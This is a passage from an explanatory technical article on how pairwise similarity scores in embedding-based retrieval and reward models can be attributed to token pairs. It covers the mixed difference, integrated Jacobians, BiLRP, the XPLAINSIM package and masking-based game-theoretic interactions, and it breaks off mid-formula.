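# Explaining pairwise similarity judgments in embedding-based reward and retrieval models

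## What is a similarity judgment, and why must it be explained by pairs of features?

In machine learning, a similarity judgment is a model's numerical score for how alike two inputs are. The inputs may be two sentences, a search query and a document, or a caption and a photograph. Search systems use these scores to rank documents, and chatbots that look up sources before answering often find them the same way. Some reward models, which grade an AI system's answers during training, also compare two texts this way, although the common kind scores a single answer on its own. In each case, the user gets a score with no explanation of what matched. Interaction attribution methods divide the score among pairs of features, one from each input, so that a person can check which word in the query was matched with which word in the document.

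### From text to score

Most of these models represent a text or an image as an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Google. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then revises each token's vector in 24 successive layers using all the others, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The model averages the revised token vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. Images and sound pass through their own encoders and enter the same transformer as if they were tokens, so the model can compare a photograph and its caption in the same space.

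The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, such as those of EmbeddingGemma 2, the dot product equals the cosine.

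Related texts score high because of contrastive training, not because of the arithmetic itself. Each training example consists of a query q, a document d⁺ that belongs to it and several documents that do not, called negatives. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from Alibaba, uses a loss of the usual form, −log(exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Z). Here s is the cosine, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over the right document and all the negatives. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the right document above the scores of the others. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), negatives that are far from the query give a weak learning signal, whereas "hard" negatives, which look relevant but are not, force the model to learn finer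 distinctions. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss determines which document should come first but not what a score of 0.8 means.

A dual encoder embeds its two inputs separately and then compares the embeddings. It is Siamese if both sides share the same weights. A cross-encoder reads both inputs together and returns one score. The main reason to prefer a dual encoder is speed. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which introduced a widely used Siamese model, gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder has to process nearly 50 million pairs, which took about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. The Siamese model embedded each sentence once, which took about five seconds in total, and computed the cosines in another hundredth of a second. Current systems often use both designs. Zhang and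 colleagues, for example, trained rerankers alongside their embedding models. These rerankers are cross-encoders that receive the query and one document in a single prompt and compute a relevance score from the model's probabilities that the next word is "yes" or "no".

For explanation, the important difference between dual encoders and cross-encoders is where they combine their two inputs. A dual encoder combines them only in the final product f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), where g and h are the two encoders. In a cross-encoder, the words of one text can influence the words of the other inside the network. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) studies CLIP, a dual encoder for images and captions. Its method computes an explanation for each encoder separately and then multiplies the two, which does not work for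 cross-encoders.

### What "similar" can mean

The word "similar" covers several relations. Two sentences can mean the same thing, or share a topic while contradicting each other. A question and the page that answers it are relevant to each other but are not paraphrases. Two texts may also just share many words. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, that similarity scores mix these relations, and the score alone does not show which one produced it.

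People's similarity ratings are themselves ambiguous. *C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) models a person's overall rating of two sentences as a weighted sum of similarities in separate respects, with unrecorded weights that each rater chooses. To remove this ambiguity, the study told raters which respect to judge. For example, raters compared a caption about a windsurfer with one about a surfer on a wave, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pair received a 5 for the base of the object, since both sports use a similar board, and a 1 for the way the object moves, since one uses a sail and the other the wave. The dataset has nearly 19,000 such items, a quarter of them set aside for testing models. On the test items, the encoder SimCSE reached a rank correlation of 47.5 (out of 100) with the human ratings, compared with 88 on a standard benchmark that doesn't specify the respect. A model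 can therefore agree well with people's overall ratings but poorly with their ratings of a particular respect.

Developers now often let the user state the kind of similarity in the input. EmbeddingGemma 2 takes a short prefix that names the task, such as web search, fact checking, clustering or sentence similarity, so the same sentence can receive different embeddings for different purposes. Training data also affects which kind of similarity a model measures. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) compares several models, including two that start from the same encoder, T5. ST5, which was fine-tuned to predict graded similarity, did best at matching human similarity ratings. GTR, which was trained on queries and passages, did well at retrieval. This difference comes from the relations the models were trained on, not from an error in either model.

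Even when the intended relation is settled, a high score is weak evidence that the relation holds. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". The cosine of their embeddings was 0.96. Inserting a negation into one sentence raised it to 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored higher than the pair that agreed.

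Text length also affects cosine scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and measured the average cosine between different comments. With DeBERTa-v3, a general language model not trained for sentence similarity, the average rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. With BGE, which was trained for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With the third encoder, mpnet, it stayed nearly flat. The average cosine between randomly drawn comments also varied widely by model, from 0.924 under DeBERTa to 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet. A cosine of 0.6 is thus a strong match under mpnet but not far above chance under BGE. To counter this, the training of EmbeddingGemma 2 includes a term that pushes the embeddings of random pairs toward right angles, partly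 to make the scores easier to interpret. But even a better-calibrated score is a single number that doesn't show which parts of the inputs produced it.

### Why scores for single features fail

Attribution is the standard approach to such questions in models with one input. It divides the model's score among the input's features, such as words or image patches, according to how much each contributed. Some attribution methods use the gradient of the score, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. Integrated gradients refines this idea by averaging the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative reference input to the real one. It then multiplies each number's average gradient by the difference in that number between the two inputs, so that the contributions add up exactly to the difference in score.

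Shapley values come from game theory. They treat the features as players who join a team one by one, and credit each feature with the average change in the score when it joins, over all possible orders of joining. These credits also add up to the total change in the score, a property known as completeness. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both first-order attributions, because they give one number to each feature. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, argued that for many tasks, understanding how the model behaves also requires knowing the interactions between features.

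A dual encoder scores two inputs by the dot product of their embeddings, a sum in which each term multiplies a number from one embedding by a number from the other. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the score depends on interactions between the inputs and not on individual features. A query word's contribution can therefore be defined only relative to a particular document.

A small constructed example shows the loss. Two toy encoders, A and B, each embed a text by adding up one vector per word. For the texts "cheap hotel" and "budget hostel", the score is then exactly the sum of four terms, one for each pair of words with one word from each text.

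| | A: budget | A: hostel | B: budget | B: hostel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| hotel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Encoder A pairs words with nearly the same meaning. Encoder B pairs "cheap" with "hostel" and "hotel" with "budget", which are at best loosely associated. Under both encoders, the total is 1 and every row and column adds up to 0.5. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives every word 0.5 under both encoders, while integrated gradients from an empty reference and Shapley values both give every word 0.25. Each text can also have the same embedding under both encoders. This happens if "cheap" is (1, 0), "hotel" is (0, 1), and "budget" and "hostel" are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) in A and swapped in B.

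The difference also affects how the encoders behave. Deleting any one of the four words lowers the score to 0.5 with either encoder. If "cheap" and "budget" are deleted together, encoder A still returns 0.5, from the pair "hotel" and "hostel", while encoder B returns 0. No one could have predicted this from the first-order numbers alone.

Pair explanations can always be reduced to first-order ones, which give each feature a single value. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) estimates pair effects by masking parts of an image and its caption, and proves this for the resulting explanations. A token's first-order value is its own effect plus a fixed fraction of the sum of all its pair effects. The pair effects cannot be recovered from these values because, as the toy encoders show, different matrices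 can produce the same values. This is why a heat map over a photograph can mark the regions that matter for the caption as a whole but does not show which word went with which region.

### The mixed difference

To isolate what two inputs contribute jointly, one needs a comparison with inputs that contribute nothing. Let r and r′ be reference inputs for the two sides. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use a row of padding tokens, which are fillers without content, and for images Moeller and colleagues use a black picture. The interaction between a and b is then the mixed difference

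f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r′) + f(r, r′)

The first term is the score to be explained. The second removes whatever b scores against an input with no content, for instance because b is long and the model gives all long texts high scores. The third does the same for a. Both subtracted terms include the score of two empty inputs, so that score is subtracted twice and the fourth term adds it back once. If the score were a sum of a function of a and a function of b, the mixed difference would be zero. For a dual encoder, it equals (g(a) − g(r)) · (h(b) − h(r′)), the dot product of the two embeddings after subtracting each one's reference embedding.

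The same subtraction works for a single pair of words, with deletion as the reference. For "cheap" and "budget", it gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 under encoder A and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 under encoder B, as in the table.

The reference terms, the three scores that involve r or r′, determine how much of the score the mixed difference captures. If they are all zero, the mixed difference equals the score. But they may be far from zero in a model that gives almost any two texts a high cosine. Suppose f(a, b) is 0.95, each input scores 0.92 against the reference, and the two references score 0.93 with each other. The mixed difference is then 0.04, so even a perfect division of it among word pairs would account for very little of the 0.95 that the user sees.

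The mixed difference is easy to divide among pairs of features when the encoder is linear. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) writes the score in this case as a sum over all pairs, where each term is the product of the two feature values and the dot product of the model's weights for them. The paper then extends this to nonlinear networks, where a pair counts if both features are present in the data and the model reacts to them jointly. Real encoders need more complex methods, either integrated Jacobians, which extend integrated gradients to two inputs, or BiLRP, which passes the score back layer by layer.

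In one example from Möller and colleagues, a Siamese encoder gave two sentences about coffee a score of 0.82, and the attribution matrix linked "coffee" to "coffee" and "not … good" to "bad". The second link involves three words, since "good" matches "bad" only because "not" is in the same sentence. A matrix of pairs has no single cell for this joint effect and has to spread it over several. Baniecki and colleagues therefore also estimate interactions between tokens of the same input, along with a constant and an effect for each single token. The resulting explanation is richer but larger. For a CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, it contains more than 25,000 interactions.

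A matrix of this kind shows which pairs mattered for one score, but not why the model treats them as a match, as Möller and colleagues stress. Three questions remain. The first is what drives the judgments of encoders, retrievers and reward models across many inputs, whether meaning, topic, shared words, or accidents such as length. The second is how reliable the explanations are, given that Opitz and colleagues warn against taking any of these methods as the one true account of a prediction. The third is how useful the explanations are to an auditor who has to decide whether an embedding model is fit to help people oversee other AI systems.

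## How can a similarity score be traced back through the network to token pairs?

The mixed difference isolates what two texts contribute jointly, but it is one number for the whole pair. Dividing it among tokens requires following each token's influence through the encoder's layers. Integrated Jacobians do this by averaging the encoder's derivatives along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. BiLRP starts from the score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, using rules specific to each layer type. Because a dual encoder combines its inputs only in the final dot product, both methods can process each text separately and multiply the results.

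### From the mixed difference to an attribution matrix

The derivation by Möller and colleagues rests on a basic fact of calculus: the difference between a function's values at two points is the integral of its derivative between them. Integrated gradients use this fact once, for a model with one input. A model with two inputs needs it twice. The derivation begins by grouping the four terms of the mixed difference:

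[f(a, b) − f(r, b)] − [f(a, r′) − f(r, r′)]

The first bracket is what text a adds to the score, compared with its reference r, when the other text is b. The second bracket is what a adds when the other text is the reference r′. Both are values of one function of y, namely f(a, y) − f(r, y), taken at y = b and at y = r′. Their difference is therefore the integral of that function's derivative as y moves from r′ to b. But the function is itself a difference, between a value at a and a value at r, so it too becomes an integral, with x moving from r to a. The mixed difference then equals

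Σᵢⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

Here i indexes the numbers in the first input and j those in the second. The mixed second derivative measures how much the score's sensitivity to number i changes when number j changes. It is zero wherever the two do not interact.

This formula holds for any differentiable model with two inputs, but the next step needs a dual encoder. The score of a dual encoder is a sum over the entries k of the embeddings, f(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) hₖ(y), so its mixed derivative is

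Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂xᵢ) (∂hₖ/∂yⱼ)

The first factor depends only on x and the second only on y, so each double integral splits into a product of two single integrals, one for each encoder.

In a cross-encoder this separation fails. The score's sensitivity to a query word depends on the document that the network is reading at the same time, so neither factor exists on its own. With 50 points on each path, a dual encoder needs derivatives at 100 points in total. A cross-encoder would need mixed second derivatives at all 2,500 combinations. (Integrated Hessians, a method for models of any form, work with second derivatives directly.)

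For a dual encoder, only the choice of path remains. Möller and colleagues take the straight line x(α) = r + α(a − r), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this line, input number i changes at the constant rate aᵢ − rᵢ, which comes out of the integral as a factor. What is left inside is an average derivative:

Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of all its derivatives, with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each number in the input. Jᵃ is the average of this table along the path, hence the name integrated Jacobian. The second text has its own, Jᵇ. Together they give the attribution matrix:

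Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) · (bⱼ − r′ⱼ)

In this formula, the product (aᵢ − rᵢ) Jᵃₖᵢ is the amount by which input i moves entry k of the embedding on the way from the reference to the real text. These amounts, taken over all k, form a vector that is input i's share of the embedding. Each cell of A is the dot product of two such shares, one from each text. The shares of text a add up to g(a) − g(r), and those of text b add up to h(b) − h(r′), so the cells of A add up to the mixed difference.

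With 768 numbers per token, two texts of ten tokens each produce a matrix of about 59 million cells. Because the cells are additive, summing all those that belong to the same pair of tokens reduces this to a ten-by-ten matrix. The sum can hide detail, though, because if a pair of tokens agrees in some dimensions and conflicts in others, the opposing cells cancel.

### Two small examples

Suppose an encoder adds up one vector per token, with cat = (1, 0), sat = (0, 1), kitten = (0.9, 0.1) and stood = (0.2, 0.7). The embedding of "cat sat" is (1, 1), that of "kitten stood" is (1.1, 0.8), and their dot product is 1.9. This encoder is linear, so its derivatives are the same everywhere on the path and need no averaging. With zero vectors as the reference, each token's share of the embedding is just its own vector, and the matrix holds the four dot products:

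| | kitten | stood |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| sat | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The cells add up to 1.9. Integrated Jacobians produce a matrix of this form for every dual encoder, as if the encoder just added token vectors. In a real transformer, though, the vector this method assigns to a token depends on the rest of the token's text.

The second example shows why the averaging matters. The first input is two numbers, a₁ and a₂, which the encoder multiplies, and the second input is a single number, b, so the score is f = a₁ · a₂ · b. At a₁ = 2, a₂ = 3 and b = 1, the score is 6. A common shortcut, gradient times input, takes the derivatives only at the real input. It gives the pairs (a₁, b) and (a₂, b) 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 each, for a total of 12, which is twice the score.

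Integration corrects this by averaging each derivative along the line from zero to (2, 3). The derivative with respect to a₁ is the current value of a₂, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by a₁ = 2 gives 3. The derivative with respect to a₂ averages 1, and multiplying it by a₂ = 3 also gives 3, so the two cells now add up to 6.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over N points. If these are evenly spaced and end at the real input, the total in this example is 6 + 6/N, which is 12 for one point, 6.6 for ten and 6.12 for 50. Moeller and colleagues show that using one point and a zero reference is identical to an earlier method, Interaction-CAM, and describe using only one point as the worst possible approximation of the integral.

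Completeness only requires the attributions to add up to the score, so it does not determine how the score is divided among the pairs. In the example, if the path first raises a₁ from 0 to 2 and then raises a₂ from 0 to 3, a₂ is still zero while a₁ is rising. As a result, a₁ gets nothing and a₂ gets all 6, and the total is still correct. The split of 3 and 3 comes from choosing a straight line, which treats both numbers evenly.

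### The exact version and the model it explains

The matrix adds up to the score only if the reference terms are zero. The simplest way to ensure this would be to use a reference input whose embedding is the zero vector, but such an input is hard to find. Möller and colleagues instead keep their reference r, a row of padding tokens as long as the text c, and subtract its embedding from the text's. If e′ is the original encoder, the new one is e(c) = e′(c) − e′(r). The reference's embedding is then the zero vector, so every score involving it is zero.

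A zero vector has no direction, so its cosine with another vector is undefined. For this reason the exact version also replaces the cosine with the plain dot product. Together these changes alter the scores, as one can see by writing u and v for the two original embeddings and c for that of a common reference:

(u − c) · (v − c) = u · v − u · c − c · v + c · c

The right-hand side is the mixed difference of the original dot product. The shifted model's score is therefore only part of the original score. The model was not trained to make that part a good measure of similarity, so it needs fine-tuning.

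Möller and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders in this way on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and trained a standard version of each on the same data. The best was S-MPNet, a sentence encoder with 12 layers. With cosine similarity, its shifted embeddings reached a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the human ratings, against 87.6 for the standard version. With the dot product, which is the score that the matrix splits among token pairs, they reached 82.6 against 83.9. The drop was larger for RoBERTa, a language model with no earlier training on sentence similarity, whose correlation with cosine similarity fell from 86.1 to 77.7. It therefore makes sense to start from a model that is already a sentence encoder.

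These figures cover only sentence similarity. Möller and colleagues did not test whether the adjusted models still work for other tasks, such as search. The dot product is also less convenient than the cosine, because a text compared with itself no longer scores exactly 1.

The exact version explains a new model with new weights, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to the original. This is a more basic limitation for anyone who wants to inspect a system already in use. An operator could avoid it by deploying the adjusted model in the first place, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have that option.

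### Unmodified models and the terms they leave out

The approximate version applies the same formula to a model as it is. Solving the identity for the score shows what the matrix then misses:

f(a, b) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ + f(a, r′) + f(r, b) − f(r, r′)

The last three terms are the reference terms. In their work on CLIP, Moeller and colleagues drop them on the assumption that an uninformative reference scores close to zero with everything. Whether this holds depends on the model, and checking it only requires embedding the two references and computing three more dot products. The derivation also works for cosine similarity if rescaling to length 1 is treated as the last step of each encoder, as long as no embedding on the path is the zero vector.

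If the reference terms turn out to be large, there is no need to throw them away. Rearranged, the identity reads

f(a, b) = f(r, r′) + [f(a, r′) − f(r, r′)] + [f(r, b) − f(r, r′)] + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

In each bracket, only one of the two texts differs from its reference, so ordinary integrated gradients can divide the first bracket among the tokens of a and the second among the tokens of b. The score then has four parts: a constant, a list of token values for each text, and the matrix of token pairs. In the earlier example of a model that gives nearly every pair of texts a high cosine, the sum is 0.93 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.95. Almost all of this score is the constant, which is the same for any two texts.

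The constant doesn't affect how a search system ranks documents, because it is the same for all of them. But the term f(r, b), the score of document b against an empty query, varies between documents. Because of this term, one document could rank clearly above another even if their pair matrices had the same total. An explanation that shows only the matrix would not show why.

### Which layer, and how many steps

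Nothing forces the path to begin at the input tokens. One can cut the network at any layer, treat the token vectors at that point as the input, and attribute the score to those. This choice largely determines the cost. For S-MPNet, Möller and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the matrix and the score:

| Attribution to | Steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
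| shallower layers | 2,500 | not yet converging |

The likely reason is that the derivatives vary more along the path when more nonlinear layers lie ahead. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because RoBERTa is equally deep, and with 2,500 steps its errors had started to converge at all layers, down to an average of 0.01 at the input. In a shallower model, S-distillRoBERTa, every layer converged with few steps. The number of steps one encoder needs therefore doesn't predict how many another will need. In the exact version, comparing the sum of the matrix with the score gives the error for each pair of texts. In an unmodified model, the sum should be compared with the mixed difference instead, because a gap between the sum and the score could come from large reference terms rather than too few steps.

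Computing power is the practical constraint. Each backward pass through the network yields the derivatives of one output number, so a Jacobian for an embedding of 768 numbers takes 768 passes. With 50 steps for each of two texts, the total is 76,800 passes. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, and attribution to a deep layer needs only the part of the network above it. Still, 1,000 steps require more than 1.5 million passes for a single pair of texts.

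Stopping at a deep layer saves most of this work but changes what the cells mean. By layer 9, the vector at the position of "coffee" contains information from the whole sentence. A large value for "coffee" and "coffee" then shows that two contextual vectors match, and part of that match may come from neighbouring words. Moeller and colleagues caution that such vectors aren't strictly tied to the input at their position.

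Attributing the score to the output layer takes the least computation but is also the least informative. In one example from Möller and colleagues, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. As expected, it had a negative contribution in attributions to layers 7 and 11 of S-MPNet, but this effect was absent in attributions to the output layer. Using a layer somewhat below the top is therefore a compromise between convergence and informativeness. Two attribution matrices are comparable only if they refer to the same layer.

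### Two different encoders

The derivation allows g and h to be different networks, so Moeller and colleagues can use it to explain CLIP. They attribute to the second-last hidden layer of both the image encoder and the text encoder, using 50 steps. Implementing this takes one added function at the chosen layer, which replaces the hidden vectors with blends of those of the reference and the real input. This is the approximate version because it leaves the weights unchanged.

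An image encoder of this type cuts the picture into square patches and treats each as a token. The attributions therefore form a three-dimensional array, with two dimensions for the height and width of the patch grid and one for the length of the caption. A 14 by 14 grid and a ten-token caption give 1,960 values. That is too many to inspect at once, but the values are additive, so they can be summed over any group of patches or tokens. The slice for the token "dog", laid over the image as a heat map, shows where the model found "dog" in the picture. For a phrase of several tokens, their slices are added together. Summing over the patches inside a box drawn on the image gives a value for each caption token.

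The same encoder can also process both inputs. CLIP is trained only to compare images with captions, but applying its image encoder to two photographs gives a value for each pair of patches, and applying its text encoder to two captions gives a matrix of values for token pairs.

### BiLRP: passing the score back layer by layer

Eberle and colleagues started with networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum of their inputs and replace a negative one with zero. If such a network has no biases (constants added at each layer), doubling its input doubles its output. Its derivatives are then the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so they don't need to be averaged. Gradient times input already gives pair values that add up to the score, a method Eberle and colleagues call Hessian × Product. The earlier example of a₁ · a₂ has a surplus of 6 because doubling both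 numbers quadruples the result instead of doubling it.

In principle, Hessian × Product is enough for a bias-free ReLU network, but it is noisy in deep networks because the gradient becomes larger, more erratic and less informative with each added layer. BiLRP avoids this noise by never computing the derivative of the whole network at once. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining classifiers. LRP starts with the output and distributes it over the neurons of the layer below, continuing layer by layer until it reaches the input. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. BiLRP assigns relevance in the same way to pairs of neurons, one from each input's pass through the network.

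At the top, the score is a sum of products, φₘ(x) φₘ(x′), one for each entry m of the embeddings. Each product is the starting relevance of one pair, which consists of entry m on both sides. Relevance then moves down by a rule. If neurons j and j′ lie one layer below k and k′, the pair (k, k′) sends the pair (j, j′) the message

Rⱼⱼ′←ₖₖ′ = [zⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) · zⱼ′ ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / S] · Rₖₖ′

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and S is the sum of the numerator over all pairs (j, j′), so that the shares add up to 1. A pair's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above. It gets a large share if both its neurons are active and both feed into a relevant pair.

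The function ρ increases positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. Suppose that in each of the two inputs, a neuron k receives two activations of 1 through weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Its activation is 0.5 in both inputs, so the pair (k, k′) has a relevance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With γ = 0, the four pairs below it receive 0.64, −0.24, −0.24 and 0.09. With γ = 0.5, they receive 0.44, −0.11, −0.11 and 0.03. Both sets add up to 0.25, but the positive and negative values that cancel each other are much smaller with γ = 0.5.

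Such cancellations accumulate over many layers, which is one way to understand the noise in Hessian × Product. Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP with γ = 0 is identical to that method. They obtained better explanations with small positive values of γ in a constructed digit-matching task. For VGG-16, an image classifier, they set γ to 0.5 near the input and reduced it in stages to 0 near the top. The theory doesn't determine these values, so the user has to choose them.

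### Splitting BiLRP into ordinary relevance passes

Applying the rule directly takes far too much computation, because a layer with 15,000 neurons has 225 million pairs, and the rule connects each of them to every pair in the next layer. Eberle and colleagues avoid this by factoring the message. Its numerator is a product of one factor for each side, and the sum S is a double sum of such products, so S is the product of two single sums. The share of the pair (j, j′) is therefore the share neuron j would get from k under ordinary LRP, multiplied by the share j′ would get from k′.

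This structure survives from layer to layer. At the top, the relevance of each pair is already a sum over m of one factor from each side. If that is true at one layer, applying the rule makes it true at the layer below. One can therefore trace each embedding entry m back to the input with ordinary LRP, separately for x and x′, and combine the results only at the end:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

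The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products between the values for x and those for x′. The result is exactly what the pairwise rule would give, and computing it takes one LRP pass per embedding entry for each input, or 2h passes in total for embeddings of h numbers.

The top layer of VGG-16 that Eberle and colleagues compared has 512 feature maps, which gives 8,192 numbers for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. To reduce this number, they added a random projection to 100 dimensions and found the explanations detailed enough. These explain the dot product after the projection, which only approximates the original one.

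The formula closely resembles the one for integrated Jacobians. In both, each input feature has a vector with one value per embedding entry, and each cell is the dot product of two such vectors. The methods differ only in how they compute the vectors. Eberle and colleagues note that other explanation techniques could replace LRP in the formula, although the theoretical derivation of the rule would no longer apply.

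### What changes in a transformer

Transformers violate the assumption behind BiLRP in several places. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average over other tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as in a₁ · a₂. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by the spread of its entries, also does not double its output when its input doubles.

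*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapts the method by holding the attention weights and the divisor in the layer normalisation fixed at their values for this text during the backward pass. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, receive relevance in proportion to their activation. All other layers follow the rule with γ = 0. These changes affect only the backward pass, so the method works on trained models without fine-tuning and leaves their scores unchanged. In the paper's tests, the relevance again added up to the score, apart from a remainder due to biases, which belong to no input token.

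Holding attention weights constant restores the total, but it gives no credit to a token that matters only because it directs attention to another token. If a₁ in the earlier example is an attention weight and a₂ is the content it lets through, holding a₁ constant gives all 6 to a₂, whereas integrating along a straight line gives 3 to each. Integrated Jacobians include the influence of attention because they differentiate the whole computation. Someone who wants to know which content the model matched may prefer to leave this influence out, but someone who wants to predict the effect of deleting a word needs to include it, since deletion also changes the attention weights.

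The table compares the versions for two texts with embeddings of 768 numbers.

| | Exact integrated Jacobians | Approximate integrated Jacobians | BiLRP for transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | fine-tuned, with shifted embeddings | unmodified | unmodified, with attention weights and normalisation held constant |
| Cells add up to | the score | the score minus the reference terms | the score minus the effect of biases |
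| Source of numerical error | too few steps | too few steps | none from integration |
| Backward passes | 1,536 per step | 1,536 per step | 1,536 in total |
| User's choices | reference, layer, steps | reference, layer, steps | propagation rules |

BiLRP takes less computation than integrated Jacobians, by a factor equal to the number of integration steps, and it can trace the score to the input tokens of a deep model without the same convergence problem. It needs no padding or black image as a reference, but it still relies on one implicitly, because its derivation expands the score around an input close to zero. In a bias-free ReLU network, the zero input has the zero embedding, so all reference terms vanish. With biases they generally don't, and the part of the score that BiLRP cannot assign to any token plays much the same role as the reference terms in an unmodified model.

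Integrated Jacobians work for any differentiable dual encoder, whereas BiLRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer and may need a new one for a new architecture. The remaining error of integrated Jacobians is also easier to interpret, because part of it shrinks with more integration steps and the reference terms account for the rest.

### A current implementation

For text, the most convenient way to try integrated Jacobians is XPLAINSIM, a Python package that Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Similar, but why?*, presented in March 2026. It uses the approximate version, so it accepts existing sentence encoders, and it adds support for multilingual models and models trained for search. The user names a model and supplies two texts, and the package returns the token matrix. (It also contains two other approaches, one that trains embeddings with separate sections for different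 aspects of meaning and one that compares graphs of the two sentences' meaning.)

The raw matrices tend to be flat, with many small values that are hard to read, so the package offers two ways to reduce them to a list of matches. MaxAlign links two tokens only if each is the other's strongest partner. In the matrix for "cat sat" and "kitten stood", it would keep cat–kitten and sat–stood and discard the other two cells, which contribute 0.3 to the total score of 1.9. FlowAlign turns high attributions into low transport costs, then minimizes the total cost of moving the weight of one text's tokens onto the other's. It can link a token to several others, so it finds more matches but also makes more mistakes.

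FlowAlign linked "dog" to "Hund" and "kitten" to "Katze" in an English and a German sentence about a dog chasing a cat, which had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Such a list is easy to check, but its links no longer sum to the similarity score. It also omits the strength of each match and the negative values, which show where the texts conflict. The full matrix is better for explaining why a score was low.

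According to Opitz and colleagues, the attribution method still requires too many computing resources to be feasible for long texts without further adaptation. That rules out many of the documents that search systems handle.

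## How can pair effects be measured by masking parts of the inputs?

Masking requires only the network's scores, whereas integrated Jacobians and BiLRP both require its weights and intermediate values. One hides some words of a caption and some patches of a photograph, records the similarity of what is left, and repeats this with other parts hidden. Comparing the scores shows which tokens jointly affect the similarity. The effect of a pair depends on which other tokens are left unmasked, so a masking method has to average over many combinations. There is more than one reasonable way to do this.

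### Tokens as players in a game

Most masking methods use mathematics from game theory, as Shapley values do. The players are the tokens of both inputs. A coalition is any set M of unmasked tokens, and its payoff v(M) is the similarity score the model returns when all other tokens are masked.

The smallest version has two players, the whole image and the whole caption. Suppose the model returns these scores:

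| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 |
| image only | 0.20 |
| caption only | 0.15 |
| both | 0.80 |

The image alone adds 0.1 to the score of the empty input, and the caption alone adds 0.05. Without an interaction, showing both would give 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. The actual score is 0.8, so the interaction is 0.55. This is the mixed difference again, 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.15 + 0.1, with hiding as the reference. A first-order method has to divide the 0.55 between the image and the caption. Shapley values give half to each, for a total of 0.375 for the image and 0.325 for the caption.

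The same subtraction extends to larger groups. The effect of three tokens, for example, is what remains of their joint score after removing the constant, the three single effects and the three pair effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that this is the only complete account of interactions that meets a few modest conditions, including that the parts add up to the full score and that a feature without influence has no interactions. But it has one term for every subset of tokens, or about 10⁶⁸ terms for an image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens. Practical methods therefore report only the effects of single tokens and pairs, and they differ in how they handle the effects of larger groups.

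### Averaging over contexts

With more than two players, the interaction of tokens i and j depends on the set T of other tokens that are visible:

Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

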